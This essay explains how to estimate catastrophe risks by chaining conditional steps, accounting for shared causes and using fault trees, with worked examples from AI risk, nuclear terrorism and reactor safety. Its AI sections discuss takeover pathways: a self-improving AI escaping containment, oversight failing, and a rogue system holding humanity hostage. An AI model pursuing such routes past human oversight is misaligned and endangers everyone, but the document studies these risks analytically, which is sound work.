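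### Steps that share a cause

To see how much conditioning can matter, suppose a pathway has five steps, and the forecaster thinks we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In the dangerous world, aligning AI is hard, developers are careless, and each step has a 90% chance of happening. In the safer world, each step has a 30% chance. Within each world, the steps are independent.

Suppose we are equally likely to live in a dangerous world, where each of five steps has a 90% chance of happening, or a safer one, where each has a 30% chance. The chance of all five steps is 0.9⁵, or 59%, in the dangerous world and 0.3⁵, or 0.2%, in the safer one. The overall probability is the average of those two, 29.6%. This is almost four times the 7.8% we would get by averaging the chance of each step first, to 60%, and then multiplying the five averages. Averaging first gives too low a figure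 because all five steps happen in the same world.

The chain rule gives the same answer if the forecaster updates after each step:

| Step | Chance of being in the dangerous world, if all earlier steps have happened | Chance of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column together gives 29.6%. By the fifth step, the forecaster should be almost sure that this is the dangerous world, and so should give that step a probability that would have seemed far too high at the start.

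A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found the same problem in the cryonics estimate. If freezing people and keeping them frozen went surprisingly well, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become big and successful. That would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology to revive them. The commenter calls adjusting each of about 30 probabilities for every such explanation a daunting task. It's usually easier to name the shared cause, estimate the probability of the whole pathway with and without it, and then average the results.

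Sometimes an earlier step makes a later one *less* likely. Carlsmith expects AI systems to cause smaller accidents before any large one, and these could lead to recalls, new laws or bans. Suppose a major AI accident has a 50% chance of happening, and would have a 50% chance of being followed by a permanent loss of control if nobody learned from it. If the accident frightens governments into action and this cuts the second figure to 30%, the chance of both falls from 25% to 15%. So showing that the steps are connected is not enough to show that the estimate is too low.

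### Several routes to the same end

The chain rule applies when every step must happen. The calculation is different when any one of several events would be enough, and a fault tree can represent both cases. The analyst puts the failure at the top and works down to its possible causes, connecting them with gates. An AND gate means that every cause below it must be present, and an OR gate means that one is enough. Engineers use fault trees to analyse nuclear power plants.

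Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for AI. The pathway begins with a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself until it becomes a superintelligence. Near the top of the tree, an AND gate joins six conditions:

- It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- People create a seed AI.
- Attempts to contain it fail.
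- Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
- It doesn't make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents the catastrophe, so the tree is useful for finding places to intervene even without probabilities. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because many of the inputs are so uncertain that estimating them rigorously would take much more research. Any number they gave would also be hard to compare with Carlsmith's, because Barrett and Baum assume, for the purposes of the model, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe and that the AI still has to use its position to cause one.

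The OR gates matter lower down. For example, suppose three projects might each create a seed AI, with a 30%, a 20% and a 10% chance of success. As with annual risks, adding these would give too high a total. If the projects are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 49.6%.

The projects probably aren't independent, since they all rely on the same science. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nobody can build a seed AI, and that otherwise the three projects have a 60%, 40% and 20% chance of success. Each project's overall chance is the same as before, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 40.4%. A shared cause therefore raises the probability at an AND gate, where *all* of several things must happen, and lowers it at an OR gate, where *at least one* must. Barrett and Baum sensibly make this particular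 shared cause a separate condition at the top of the list.

Long lists of routes create the opposite error to the multiple-stage fallacy, making the outcome seem too probable. Someone reluctant to assign probabilities below 1% will give 20 far-fetched routes 1% each and get a total of 18%. If the true figure for each route is 0.1%, the total is only 2%. The error is harder to catch when someone gives no numbers and just says that there are so many ways for things to go wrong. Routes can also overlap, and Tversky and Koehler found that listing the ways an outcome could happen tends to make it seem more probable.

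A forecaster can limit double counting by asking how much probability each new route adds in futures where no earlier route has already led to catastrophe. The twentieth route on a list usually adds very little.

### Asking how humanity survives

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, turn the question round in *AI Survival Stories*. They start from the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent it. They find four main possibilities, which came up earlier as ways humanity could survive, and each has its own difficulty:

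- Technical plateau, where the science gets stuck: AI has improved quickly, a great deal of money and talent is going into it, and AI systems may soon help to build better ones.
- Cultural plateau, where humanity bans the research: the whole world would have to agree, and everyone involved would gain by carrying on.
- Alignment, where powerful systems have harmless goals: they may compete with people for resources, and may object to people's plans to control them.
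- Oversight, where people catch the dangerous systems: the more powerful the systems become, the more reliable the safeguards have to be, and there are limits to how reliable people can make them.

Cappelen and his co-authors compare the four survival stories to slices of Swiss cheese, which let a disaster through only if their holes line up. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the chain rule applies again, this time to the failures. Someone who gives each layer a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, gets a risk of about 6%. To bring the risk below 0.1%, the average chance of failure would have to be under 18%. They argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk.

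"Every step towards catastrophe happens" and "every route to safety fails" can describe the same event, so neither framing is more correct, and a consistent person would give both the same probability. But the framing affects what people feel they have to justify. Someone reading Carlsmith's list can doubt each premise and feel that Carlsmith has to defend it, while someone reading *AI Survival Stories* has to say which layer will hold, and why. Cappelen and colleagues see this as an advantage, because sceptics often rely on assumptions about the future that they have never examined.

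That's a good reason to try both framings, but shifting the burden of proof doesn't change the probability. A sceptic's inability to say which layer will hold doesn't prove danger, just as being unable to picture a catastrophe doesn't prove safety. The errors Yudkowsky describes can also affect the survival framing. If a worldwide ban has a 95% chance of failing and a forecaster is reluctant to give such a high number, their estimate of the total risk will be too low.

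The layers' failures can also share a cause. Fierce competition between companies would make it harder to agree on a ban, leave less time for alignment and encourage people to cut corners on oversight. If each of the four layers has a 90% chance of failing in a world with fierce competition and 30% in a calmer one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the risk is 33%. Multiplying each layer's average failure chance of 60% would give only 13%.

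Kate Vredenburgh, of the London School of Economics, questions whether one layer is always enough. She distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden attack by a powerful system, from risks that build up gradually. She compares the gradual kind to a financial crisis, which no single bank causes. Banks slowly run down their reserves and come to depend on one another, and everything seems fine until a shock brings many of them down together. In the same way, many fairly ordinary AI systems might together weaken economies, governments and armies until a shock caused a collapse. A technical plateau would not prevent this, because no system would have to be extremely powerful.

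If Vredenburgh is right, the calculation needs another term, for catastrophes that happen even though one of the layers holds. With the 50% figures above, a 1% chance of such a catastrophe would raise the total from 6.3% to 7.2%. That correction is small, but it would be most of the total for someone who was confident in one of the layers and had put the risk at 0.1%. She also points out that gradual damage gives less warning. Accidents might persuade people to ban a dangerous technology, but if a system absorbs every shock until it suddenly fails, people have no reason to act in time.

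### When people disagree about every step

A simulation that pooled 42 people's answers seemed to show that the usual estimates of AI risk are much too high. The people surveyed were recruited from online communities that discuss AI risk, and they gave probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises that assumed the AI would be invented. The simulation picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. The mean of the results was a little under 10%, but more than half of them were below 3%. The person who ran the simulation concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low.

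A smaller example shows why the mean and the median (the middle result) are so different. Suppose a pathway has two steps, and for each step half the people asked say 10% and the other half say 90%. Picking one answer at random for each step and multiplying the two gives 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%. One low answer makes the product small, because multiplying by another probability can't raise it. Most results are therefore low, and a few high ones pull up the mean.

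The mean is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to act. If there is a 50% chance that a bridge is sound and a 50% chance that it has a 40% risk of collapsing under the next lorry, the driver faces a 20% risk. Knowing that half of the possible bridges are safe wouldn't help the driver unless he could find out which kind this one is. The simulation is more useful as a reason to investigate which of the possible cases is the real one.

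Picking each answer from a different person also treats the steps as unrelated, but someone who is pessimistic about one step is often pessimistic about the others. In the two-step example, suppose half the people say 10% for both steps and the other half say 90% for both. The first half then arrive at 1% and the second at 81%, so the mean rises from 25% to 41%. In the real survey, multiplying each person's own answers together gives a mean of about 17%, compared with just under 10% when the computer mixed answers from different people. Even the 17% describes only what 42 people believed. The spread of their answers measures how much they disagreed, and doesn't show what share of possible worlds is safe.

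### Five reasons for optimism

The old argument about multiplying steps came back in 2026, when a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He put the chance that misaligned AI will kill or permanently disempower everyone at 2.6%. Max Harms, who works on alignment at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a long reply, and sets out the estimate as five things that could prevent the catastrophe:

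| What could prevent it | Chance that it does, if the ones above it didn't | Chance that it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds AI that could seize power | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes the AI safe enough | 70% | 30% |
| Researchers invent better methods that work | 70% | 30% |
| An alarming near miss leads people to shut the AI down and ban it | 60% | 40% |
| Even advanced AI can't defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |

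Multiplying the values in the last column gives 2.6%. Bentham's Bulldog calls such a risk insane and wants the world to do far more about it.

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had not committed it, because he had conditioned each figure on the failure of the others. He also argued that his case differed from Silver's, since Trump was very likely to get through the later stages if he got through the first few, whereas a misaligned AI would be far from certain to kill everyone.

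Harms thinks Bentham's Bulldog still made all three of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Calling a probability conditional doesn't mean it was estimated that way, and Bentham's Bulldog had defended his doubts by taking "the outside view on each step", which roughly means judging each one by a general impression without working through the details. Harms objects that someone who has already assumed several steps happened can't go back to a general impression for each new one. He illustrates this by dividing survival, instead of catastrophe, into steps, since humanity survives the next hundred years only if it survives each one. Someone who feels that 99% is about right for each year ends up with a 63% chance that AI kills everyone. Guessing at each step can therefore make catastrophe look likely or unlikely, depending on whether a person divides up survival or catastrophe.

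The table partly supports Harms. Bentham's Bulldog gives better alignment methods the same 70% chance of working as ordinary training, even though his estimate for them should assume that ordinary training has already failed. That failure would be evidence that alignment is hard. If it lowered the chance for better methods to 40%, the total would double to 5.2%. If everyone's reliance on the AI by then also cut the chance of a ban from 60% to 30%, the total would be 9%. The failure might instead frighten people into working much harder on alignment and make a ban easier. Harms has identified the right numbers to argue about, but neither man's general point about multiplication can determine what they should be.

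Harms mentions three missing routes to catastrophe: people deliberately using a superintelligence to do harm, a single rogue system holding humanity hostage while most others behave well, and a slow loss of influence to AI. Bentham's Bulldog had partly covered these by giving misuse a separate 8%, about three times the 2.6% risk under debate. The 2.6% is therefore only part of his total for AI.

Harms also applied the argument about many steps to the row on near misses. For a near miss to save humanity, the AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. If each of those steps has an 80% chance, the row's probability is 33% instead of 60%, and the overall risk rises to 4.4%. A commenter on Harms's post, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, replied that if catastrophe requires many things to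 go wrong, only one of them has to go right to prevent it. That is true of the table as a whole, where any row is enough to prevent the catastrophe, but Harms was describing a single row, in which several things all have to go right. A fault tree would show both relationships, with an AND gate under one branch of an OR gate.

Some of the disagreement was about what a row meant. Bentham's Bulldog had written that "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers) might make AI safe by default. Harms argued that this method teaches a model to please people and can't produce real alignment. Another commenter pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog was using the term loosely for all current alignment methods, and Harms conceded that much of that part of his reply might not address what Bentham's Bulldog meant. On the narrow reading, 70% looks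 too high for ordinary training, but then the other current methods belong in the row below and should raise the figure there. The total should be the same on either reading, as long as anyone who moves a method between rows re-estimates both.

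## Nuclear terrorism as a test case

Nuclear terrorism is a better test of the methods than an estimate like Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6%, which nobody can yet check against events. Several forecasts of nuclear terrorism had deadlines that have now passed. Analysts also largely agree on the pathway: a terrorist group decides it wants a nuclear bomb, obtains the material, builds a working device, takes it to a city and detonates it. Yet their estimates range from more than 50% within a decade to less than one in three billion for a single attempt.

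### Allison's forecast

In *Nuclear Terrorism: The Ultimate Preventable Catastrophe* (2004), Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, judged that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack within the next decade was more likely than not. In a later article, also titled *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalls that he added the forecast because early readers told him Washington would want to know how likely an attack was *now*. He also bet sceptical colleagues $51 against their $49 that one would happen by the end of 2014.

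Allison (2009), in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, gives his reasons for such a forecast. Al-Qaeda wanted a bomb, and Osama bin Laden had called getting one a religious duty. Material was available, since police had seized stolen material in 18 documented cases and neither Russian nor American officials could promise that no more was missing. Weapons scientists thought a group that had the material could build a crude device, and smugglers routinely get drugs across borders. Allison also cites people who were at least as worried, including Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb and put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20% a year. At that rate, the chance over ten years is 89%.

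This is almost purely a plausibility argument. All four claims are evidence that a group *could* get past a step, but Allison gives no probability for any of them and doesn't combine them. The forecast is his own judgement, informed by long experience.

Allison's forecast also shifted. In *Atomic Obsession*, John Mueller (2010), a political scientist at Ohio State University and the best-known sceptic, quotes the 2004 forecast as referring to an attack "on America". Allison's later accounts include a bomb anywhere in the world, which is more likely. Mueller also dislikes the words "on the current path". If no attack comes, Allison can say that governments changed course, and nobody can say exactly what the old course was.

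### Bunn's model

Matthew Bunn, a colleague of Allison's at Harvard, put numbers on the steps. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance of making a serious attempt in any year. That is 0.6 attempts a year, or six in a decade. A group can try to get the material in four ways:

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success | Share × chance |
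|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with inside help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| A government hands it over | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The last column adds up to a 20% chance of obtaining the material per attempt. Bunn then gives the group a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating the bomb. Multiplying the three gives 5.6% per attempt, which works out to 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years.

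Bunn calls these inputs "one plausible estimate" and invites readers to try their own. When he halves the chances of obtaining the material and of building the bomb, the ten-year risk drops to 8%. He also assumes that each group has a 30% chance of making an attempt each year. The three to six attempts he knew of in the previous fifteen years imply only 10% to 20%, but he chose the higher figure to allow for undetected attempts. With only the known attempts, his model gives a ten-year risk of 11% to 21%.

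Even less evidence supports the estimated chances of success. If an attempt has a 20% chance of obtaining the material, six in a row will fail 26% of the time, so a record of failures doesn't contradict Bunn's estimate, though it would fit a 1% chance better.

Explicit inputs let readers check the work. Bunn uses the model to compare policies, and reports that a counterterrorism campaign that removed a fifth of the groups and made the rest 40% less likely to succeed would cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 9.4%. Better security at nuclear sites would cut it only to 14%. But the first calculation mistakenly applies the 40% reduction to the annual risk (3.4%) instead of the chance of success per attempt (5.6%). With this corrected, the campaign cuts the risk to 15%, about the same as better security. Readers couldn't find an error like this in Allison's forecast, because it contains no calculation.

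### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 85 security experts to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their average answer was 29.2%, almost exactly what Bunn's model gives. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) collects later writers' interpretations of the survey.

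Allison cites both figures in support of his view, but the match means little, and Bunn himself says it is a coincidence. The survey question also covered attacks by governments, although 79% of the experts thought terrorists were more likely to be responsible. The median answer was only 20%, so some high answers must have pulled up the average. Allison was also one of the 85 experts, so the average he cites includes his own answer.

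Lugar's office also did not draw a random sample. Baxter and colleagues quote a *Wall Street Journal* column by Carl Bialik, who argued that arms experts tend to overstate the risk because a greater risk makes their expertise more valuable. He may be right, but we still wouldn't know how far to lower their estimates.

### Mueller's twenty barriers

Mueller thinks all these figures are far too high. He lists 20 barriers a group would have to overcome in the scenario most analysts consider most likely. Many of them depend more on how people behave than on physics. Corrupt insiders have to stay loyal, smugglers have to resist the reward money, neighbours must not become curious, and nobody on the team can talk or lose heart over months of work.

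If the group has an even chance of getting past each of the 20 barriers, its chance of getting past them all is (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. Mueller considers even odds absurdly generous. If the chance at each barrier is one in three, the overall chance is 1 in 3,486,784,401. Both figures are for a single attempt. With a hundred attempts, the chance of at least one success would rise to about 1 in 10,000 in the first case and 1 in 35 million in the second, but Mueller finds it hard to imagine more than a dozen or so attempts.

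Mueller's list of barriers is a useful corrective to accounts that call one step after another "not impossible", but his arithmetic is much weaker. He uses the same odds for every barrier, so the result depends on how many he lists, and he says that one of them could just as well be three. If he had split it, there would be 22 barriers, and even odds at each would give 1 in 4.2 million, although the terrorists' task would be no harder. He also quotes an example from the analyst Michael Levi, in which ten barriers and an 80% chance of overcoming each give an overall chance of about 11%.

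Allison replied that some of the 20 steps would already be complete before an attempt began, and that others were unnecessary. This criticism is fair, but it isn't enough to support the higher estimates. With five steps removed, even odds at each of the remaining 15 still give a chance of only 1 in 33,000, compared with Bunn's 1 in 18.

### Where the gap comes from

Bunn's model and Mueller's list cover the same pathway, so they can be compared. Five of Mueller's barriers are about obtaining the material, ten about getting it to a workshop and building the device, and five about delivering and detonating it.

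| Stage | Bunn | Mueller, even odds | Bunn's figure is higher by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining the material | 20% | 3.1% | 6 |
| Building a working device | 40% | 0.1% | 410 |
| Delivering and detonating it | 70% | 3.1% | 22 |
| Whole attempt | 5.6% | 0.0001% | 59,000 |

The largest disagreement is about building the device, partly because of a real dispute about how hard the work is. Allison quotes a weapons designer who called it very easy for anyone who has the material, while Mueller quotes a book co-written by Garwin, which said that nobody could do it quickly or with high confidence. The gap is also wide because half of Mueller's barriers happen to fall in this stage. A group would need an 87% chance of clearing each of 20 barriers to match Bunn's 5.6%. Few people could say confidently whether a typical barrier deserves 50% or 87%, yet that choice changes the overall probability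 by a factor of 59,000.

The number of groups and attempts matters far less. In *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn lists only al-Qaeda, some groups from the North Caucasus and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as having sought nuclear weapons. His 2006 model gives a 16% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack over ten years if there is a single group, and 50% if there are a dozen attempts instead of six.

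Dependence between the barriers could matter a great deal. Mueller tried to choose independent barriers and concedes that a few aren't, strictly speaking. He argues that this hardly matters, since even raising the chance a thousandfold would leave it at 1 in 3.5 million. But a shared cause can raise the chance by more than that. Suppose one attempt in ten comes from an exceptionally capable group with a 90% chance at every barrier, and the other nine come from groups with about 46%. The average at each barrier is still 50%, but the chance that an attempt succeeds is 1.2%, over 12,000 times higher than one in a million.

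Whether anyone notices the theft may be another cause that the barriers share. Several of Mueller's barriers are hard to overcome because the police are on high alert and governments are offering huge rewards. If a theft went unnoticed, all of those barriers would become easier to overcome together. Allison points out that in none of the 18 documented cases had anyone reported the material missing.

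Mueller could answer that his even odds already assume the group has passed the earlier barriers. But 50% would then no longer be obviously generous for the last few barriers, since only a very able group would have reached them. Whether such a group has ever existed is a separate question, on which even Allison is closer to Mueller than one might expect, because he thinks poor organisation has been the terrorists' main weakness.

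Neither calculation accounts for learning. Mueller expects defenders to fix whatever flaw a foiled plot exposes, which would make the next attempt harder. Bunn points out that terrorists may respond to better security by recruiting more people and improving their tactics, but his model gives every attempt the same chance of success. His ten-year probability of 29% would fall to 19% if each failure cut the next attempt's chance by a fifth, and rise to 44% if each failure raised it by a fifth.

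### A "virtual risk"?

Faced with estimates this far apart, Downes and Hobbs (2017), in *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, conclude that nobody can put a meaningful number on nuclear terrorism. They take the term "virtual risk" from the risk researcher John Adams. People can see some risks for themselves and need scientists to detect others, such as cholera in drinking water. A risk is virtual when even experts have too little information to give it a probability. Downes and Hobbs give the example of an invasion by hostile aliens.

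They think nuclear terrorism belongs in the same category because of what they call the knowledge gap, the distance between the data analysts have and the event they want to predict. For instance, Bunn's figures for the black market draw on two groups, al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, and neither obtained any nuclear material.

Downes and Hobbs also object to the kind of model Bunn used, an event tree, a branching diagram that gives a conditional probability to each later branch. Engineers use event trees for reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, change their plans in response to new defenses. After airports brought in metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, with a similar loss of life. An event tree also requires the analyst to enter the chance that a group will try the black market. That choice depends on the group's whole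 strategy, which is what the analyst wanted to learn from the model.

They would still keep the models, but use them to organise people's thinking and find out where experts disagree. The comparison of Bunn's stages with Mueller's barriers supports this approach. Even if every number in it were wrong, researchers could still use it to see that they should study the building stage and whether anyone would notice a theft.

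Their stronger claim, that no number means anything, goes too far. Unlike alien invasion, nuclear terrorism has a record of attempts to get the material, and that record rules some numbers out. If an attempt had a 90% chance of obtaining the material, the chance of six straight failures would be one in a million. As with nuclear war, though, the record sets an upper limit on the probability but no lower limit.

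The size of the disagreement is also a poor measure of how little anyone can know about the risk, because one extreme figure from a weak method can widen the range. Downes and Hobbs write that experts' *annual* estimates range from one in three billion to more than one in two, but Allison's forecast was for a decade and Mueller's figure was for a single attempt. An even chance over a decade is 6.7% a year. With Bunn's figure of 0.6 attempts a year, Mueller's lower figure becomes about 1 in 5.8 billion a year. These annual figures still differ by a factor of almost 400 million, but most of that gap comes from multiplying one third by itself 20 times, an exercise that Mueller calls tentative and perhaps only illustrative.

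Some decisions depend on the probability. Bunn puts the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so a 1% risk per decade means an expected loss of $4 billion a year. With Mueller's estimate of one in a million per attempt and Bunn's rate of attempts, the expected loss is about $2.3 million a year, which would justify little spending on prevention. Allison may be right that the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance hardly matters when the consequences are so terrible, but the difference between 1% and one in a million certainly matters. Cheap measures can still be worth taking under either estimate. Mueller and Allison both want governments to lock up the world's stocks of nuclear material.

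### Two decades without an attack

Allison's deadline passed at the end of 2014 without an attack. He wrote that he was happy to lose his bets, but he didn't accept that he had been wrong. He compared his forecast to a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads. Nobody can conclude much about such a coin from a single tails, and he said it would take a lifetime without an attack to prove his estimate wrong.

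He is right that one failure doesn't refute a forecast of 51%. By the usual 5% standard, it would take five quiet decades in a row. But nobody has to wait for a refutation before becoming less confident. Suppose someone in 2004 thought it equally likely that a given forecast was right and that an attack had practically no chance of happening. Each quiet decade should then reduce their confidence in the forecast as follows:

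| Forecast for each decade | Chance of two quiet decades if the forecast is right | Confidence after one | Confidence after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 20% |
| 29% | 50% | 42% | 34% |
| 1% | 98% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

Two decades without a nuclear terrorist attack are fairly strong evidence against a forecast of 50% per decade, but almost none against a forecast of 1%. Someone who was initially half convinced of the 50% forecast would have put the risk for the first decade at 25%, and should now put it at 10% for the next. Someone who was initially 90% convinced would still be 69% convinced. People who thought the risk was 1% per decade have learned almost nothing from the two decades, so sceptics who treat the absence of an attack as proof that they were right are mistaken.

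This assumes that the risk stayed the same, but Allison's forecast was about what would happen if governments did nothing more, and they did a good deal. Allison reports that the United States and its allies killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders, and that the number of countries with weapons-usable material fell from 38 in 2009 to 24 in 2016. Ukraine had enough material for 15 bombs in 2010 and had given it all up by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and armed groups took over government buildings in the country's east.

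If precautions like these reduced the risk from 50% to 10% per decade, there would be an 81% chance of two decades without an attack even if Allison had been right about the old path. Confidence in his forecast would then fall only from 50% to 45%. Ukraine gives some reason to think the precautions worked, because the material was gone before the fighting began. But anyone who defends the old forecast this way also has to lower the current estimate to 10% per decade.

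Allison doesn't lower his estimate. He thinks the progress has been offset by new dangers, including North Korea's growing arsenal, Pakistan's smaller and more portable weapons, and the end of most nuclear security cooperation between the United States and Russia. At the end of 2017, after weighing the progress against these dangers, he put the chance of an attack by the end of 2024 at 51% or higher, and said this was his gut feeling. That estimate already took the precautions into account, so they can't explain away a second decade without an attack.

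The second forecast also implied an annual risk about 40% higher than the first, despite thirteen years without an attack. His 2004 forecast covered ten years, and 51% over ten years is about 6.9% a year. By the end of 2017, three years of the new decade had passed, and 51% over the remaining seven is 9.7% a year. Yet in the same article he doubts whether analysts understand terrorism well enough, because hardly anyone after September 2001 would have predicted sixteen years without another attack that killed more than 100 people in the United States.

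## Allowing for omissions and mistakes

Bunn's model of nuclear terrorism shows how a careful estimate can fail through omissions and mistakes. It gives terrorists four ways to obtain nuclear material, so if there is a fifth that nobody has thought of, its estimate of the total risk is too low. Bunn also miscalculated how much a counterterrorism campaign would reduce the risk. Adding known routes and shared causes to a fault tree doesn't protect an analyst from the ones he has missed or from errors in his own reasoning.

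### Missing branches

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete (*Fault Trees*, 2012, a reprint of a 1978 paper). The tree showed why a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many failures out of 100 belonged under each branch.

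Some people saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that branch should have grown by as much as the three were worth to people who saw the full tree. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Group | Missing branches | "Other" in the full tree | "Other" should have become | "Other" became |
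|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics, who had an average of about 15 years' experience, almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, because with the same branches missing, the mechanics made about 40% of the necessary adjustment and the students only 16%. With just 29 mechanics, though, the difference could be luck, and either way the mechanics overlooked more than half of what was missing.

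In a second study, people who saw an incomplete tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. This result is more worrying for anyone estimating the probability of a catastrophe, because it means an incomplete list of causes can lower the estimated total as well as distort each cause's share of it.

Suppose a mechanic adds up the probabilities of the causes on the short list and gets a 1% chance that a car won't start. If he thinks the list leaves out 21.5% of failures, he will raise his estimate to 1.3%. If it really leaves out 44.1%, he should raise it to 1.8%. That error is modest, but people know roughly how cars fail, whereas nobody knows what share of the routes to an AI catastrophe the published lists leave out.

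Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible reasons why people don't move the missing causes to "other": the causes don't come to mind, people are unsure which causes belong under which heading, or they trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important ones. That trust would be reasonable in everyday life, but it's a poor basis for judging a list of ways the world might end.

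Slovic and colleagues also collected cases in which experts had overlooked a route to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo hold would destroy vital controls. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, engineers had assumed that the five emergency cooling systems would fail independently, but the cables for several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire in 1975 damaged all five cooling systems.

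The core at Browns Ferry didn't melt, because the operators improvised another way to cool it. Fault trees tend to leave out that kind of rescue too, so an incomplete tree can make an accident look either too unlikely or too likely. Similarly, a list of ways AI could escape control may omit things people would do to stop it, as well as routes that nobody has imagined.

### The reactor record

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the most ambitious attempt of its time to list the routes to a disaster and add up their probabilities. It took some 60 people three years and about $4 million. Earlier estimates had varied widely. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes one from the 1960s that put the likelihood of a major accident at no more than once in 500 years of operation, and another that put the chance per year between one in 100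 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

The team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Their estimate was about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The study's summary gave its accident probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues spent a year examining the study for the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978). They couldn't tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bars were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. The study had dealt poorly with failures that share a common cause, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as stated. On the other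 hand, it had used cautious assumptions from safety regulation and left out the kind of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry.

Lewis and colleagues also thought that no event tree or fault tree could be mathematically complete, and that an analyst can only try to show that whatever is missing is small. They still considered the method sound and wanted the commission to use it more. One of the seven reviewers, however, doubted that it could establish with high confidence that a core melt was much rarer than experience had already shown.

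Early in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. In March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The timing was embarrassing because the study had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation didn't reflect this. Wellock credits the study with identifying the weaknesses that led to the accident.

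The study's total is harder to judge. By 1979, American reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). At the study's rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years in total, without another core melt. The study's rate implies a 22% chance of at least one melt in that time, so the American record doesn't refute the study. Taken alone, one melt in 5,000 reactor-years suggests a rate four times higher than the study's, but it is compatible with anything from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000. Engineers and regulators also made many changes after 1979, so the record doesn't describe one unchanging risk.

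The power industry was more optimistic. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high, and could be at most four times too low. If the true rate had been a twelfth of 1 in 20,000, there would have been only about a 2% chance of even one American core melt to date. But the industry's analysts agreed that the error bars were too small, and put the error factor at 13.

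The worldwide record looks worse for the study. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The study dealt only with American plants, but it covered reactors of that type. (Chernobyl had a quite different design.) Reactors of the types it covered have run for about 16,000 reactor-years worldwide. At the study's rate, we would expect 0.8 meltdowns in that time, and there have been four. If every meltdown were independent, the chance of four or more would be about 1%, but one earthquake and the tsunami that followed caused all three at Fukushima. If we count accidents instead of reactors, there have been two, and the chance of at least two is 19%. Lewis and colleagues thought the study had dismissed earthquakes, among other causes, too easily.

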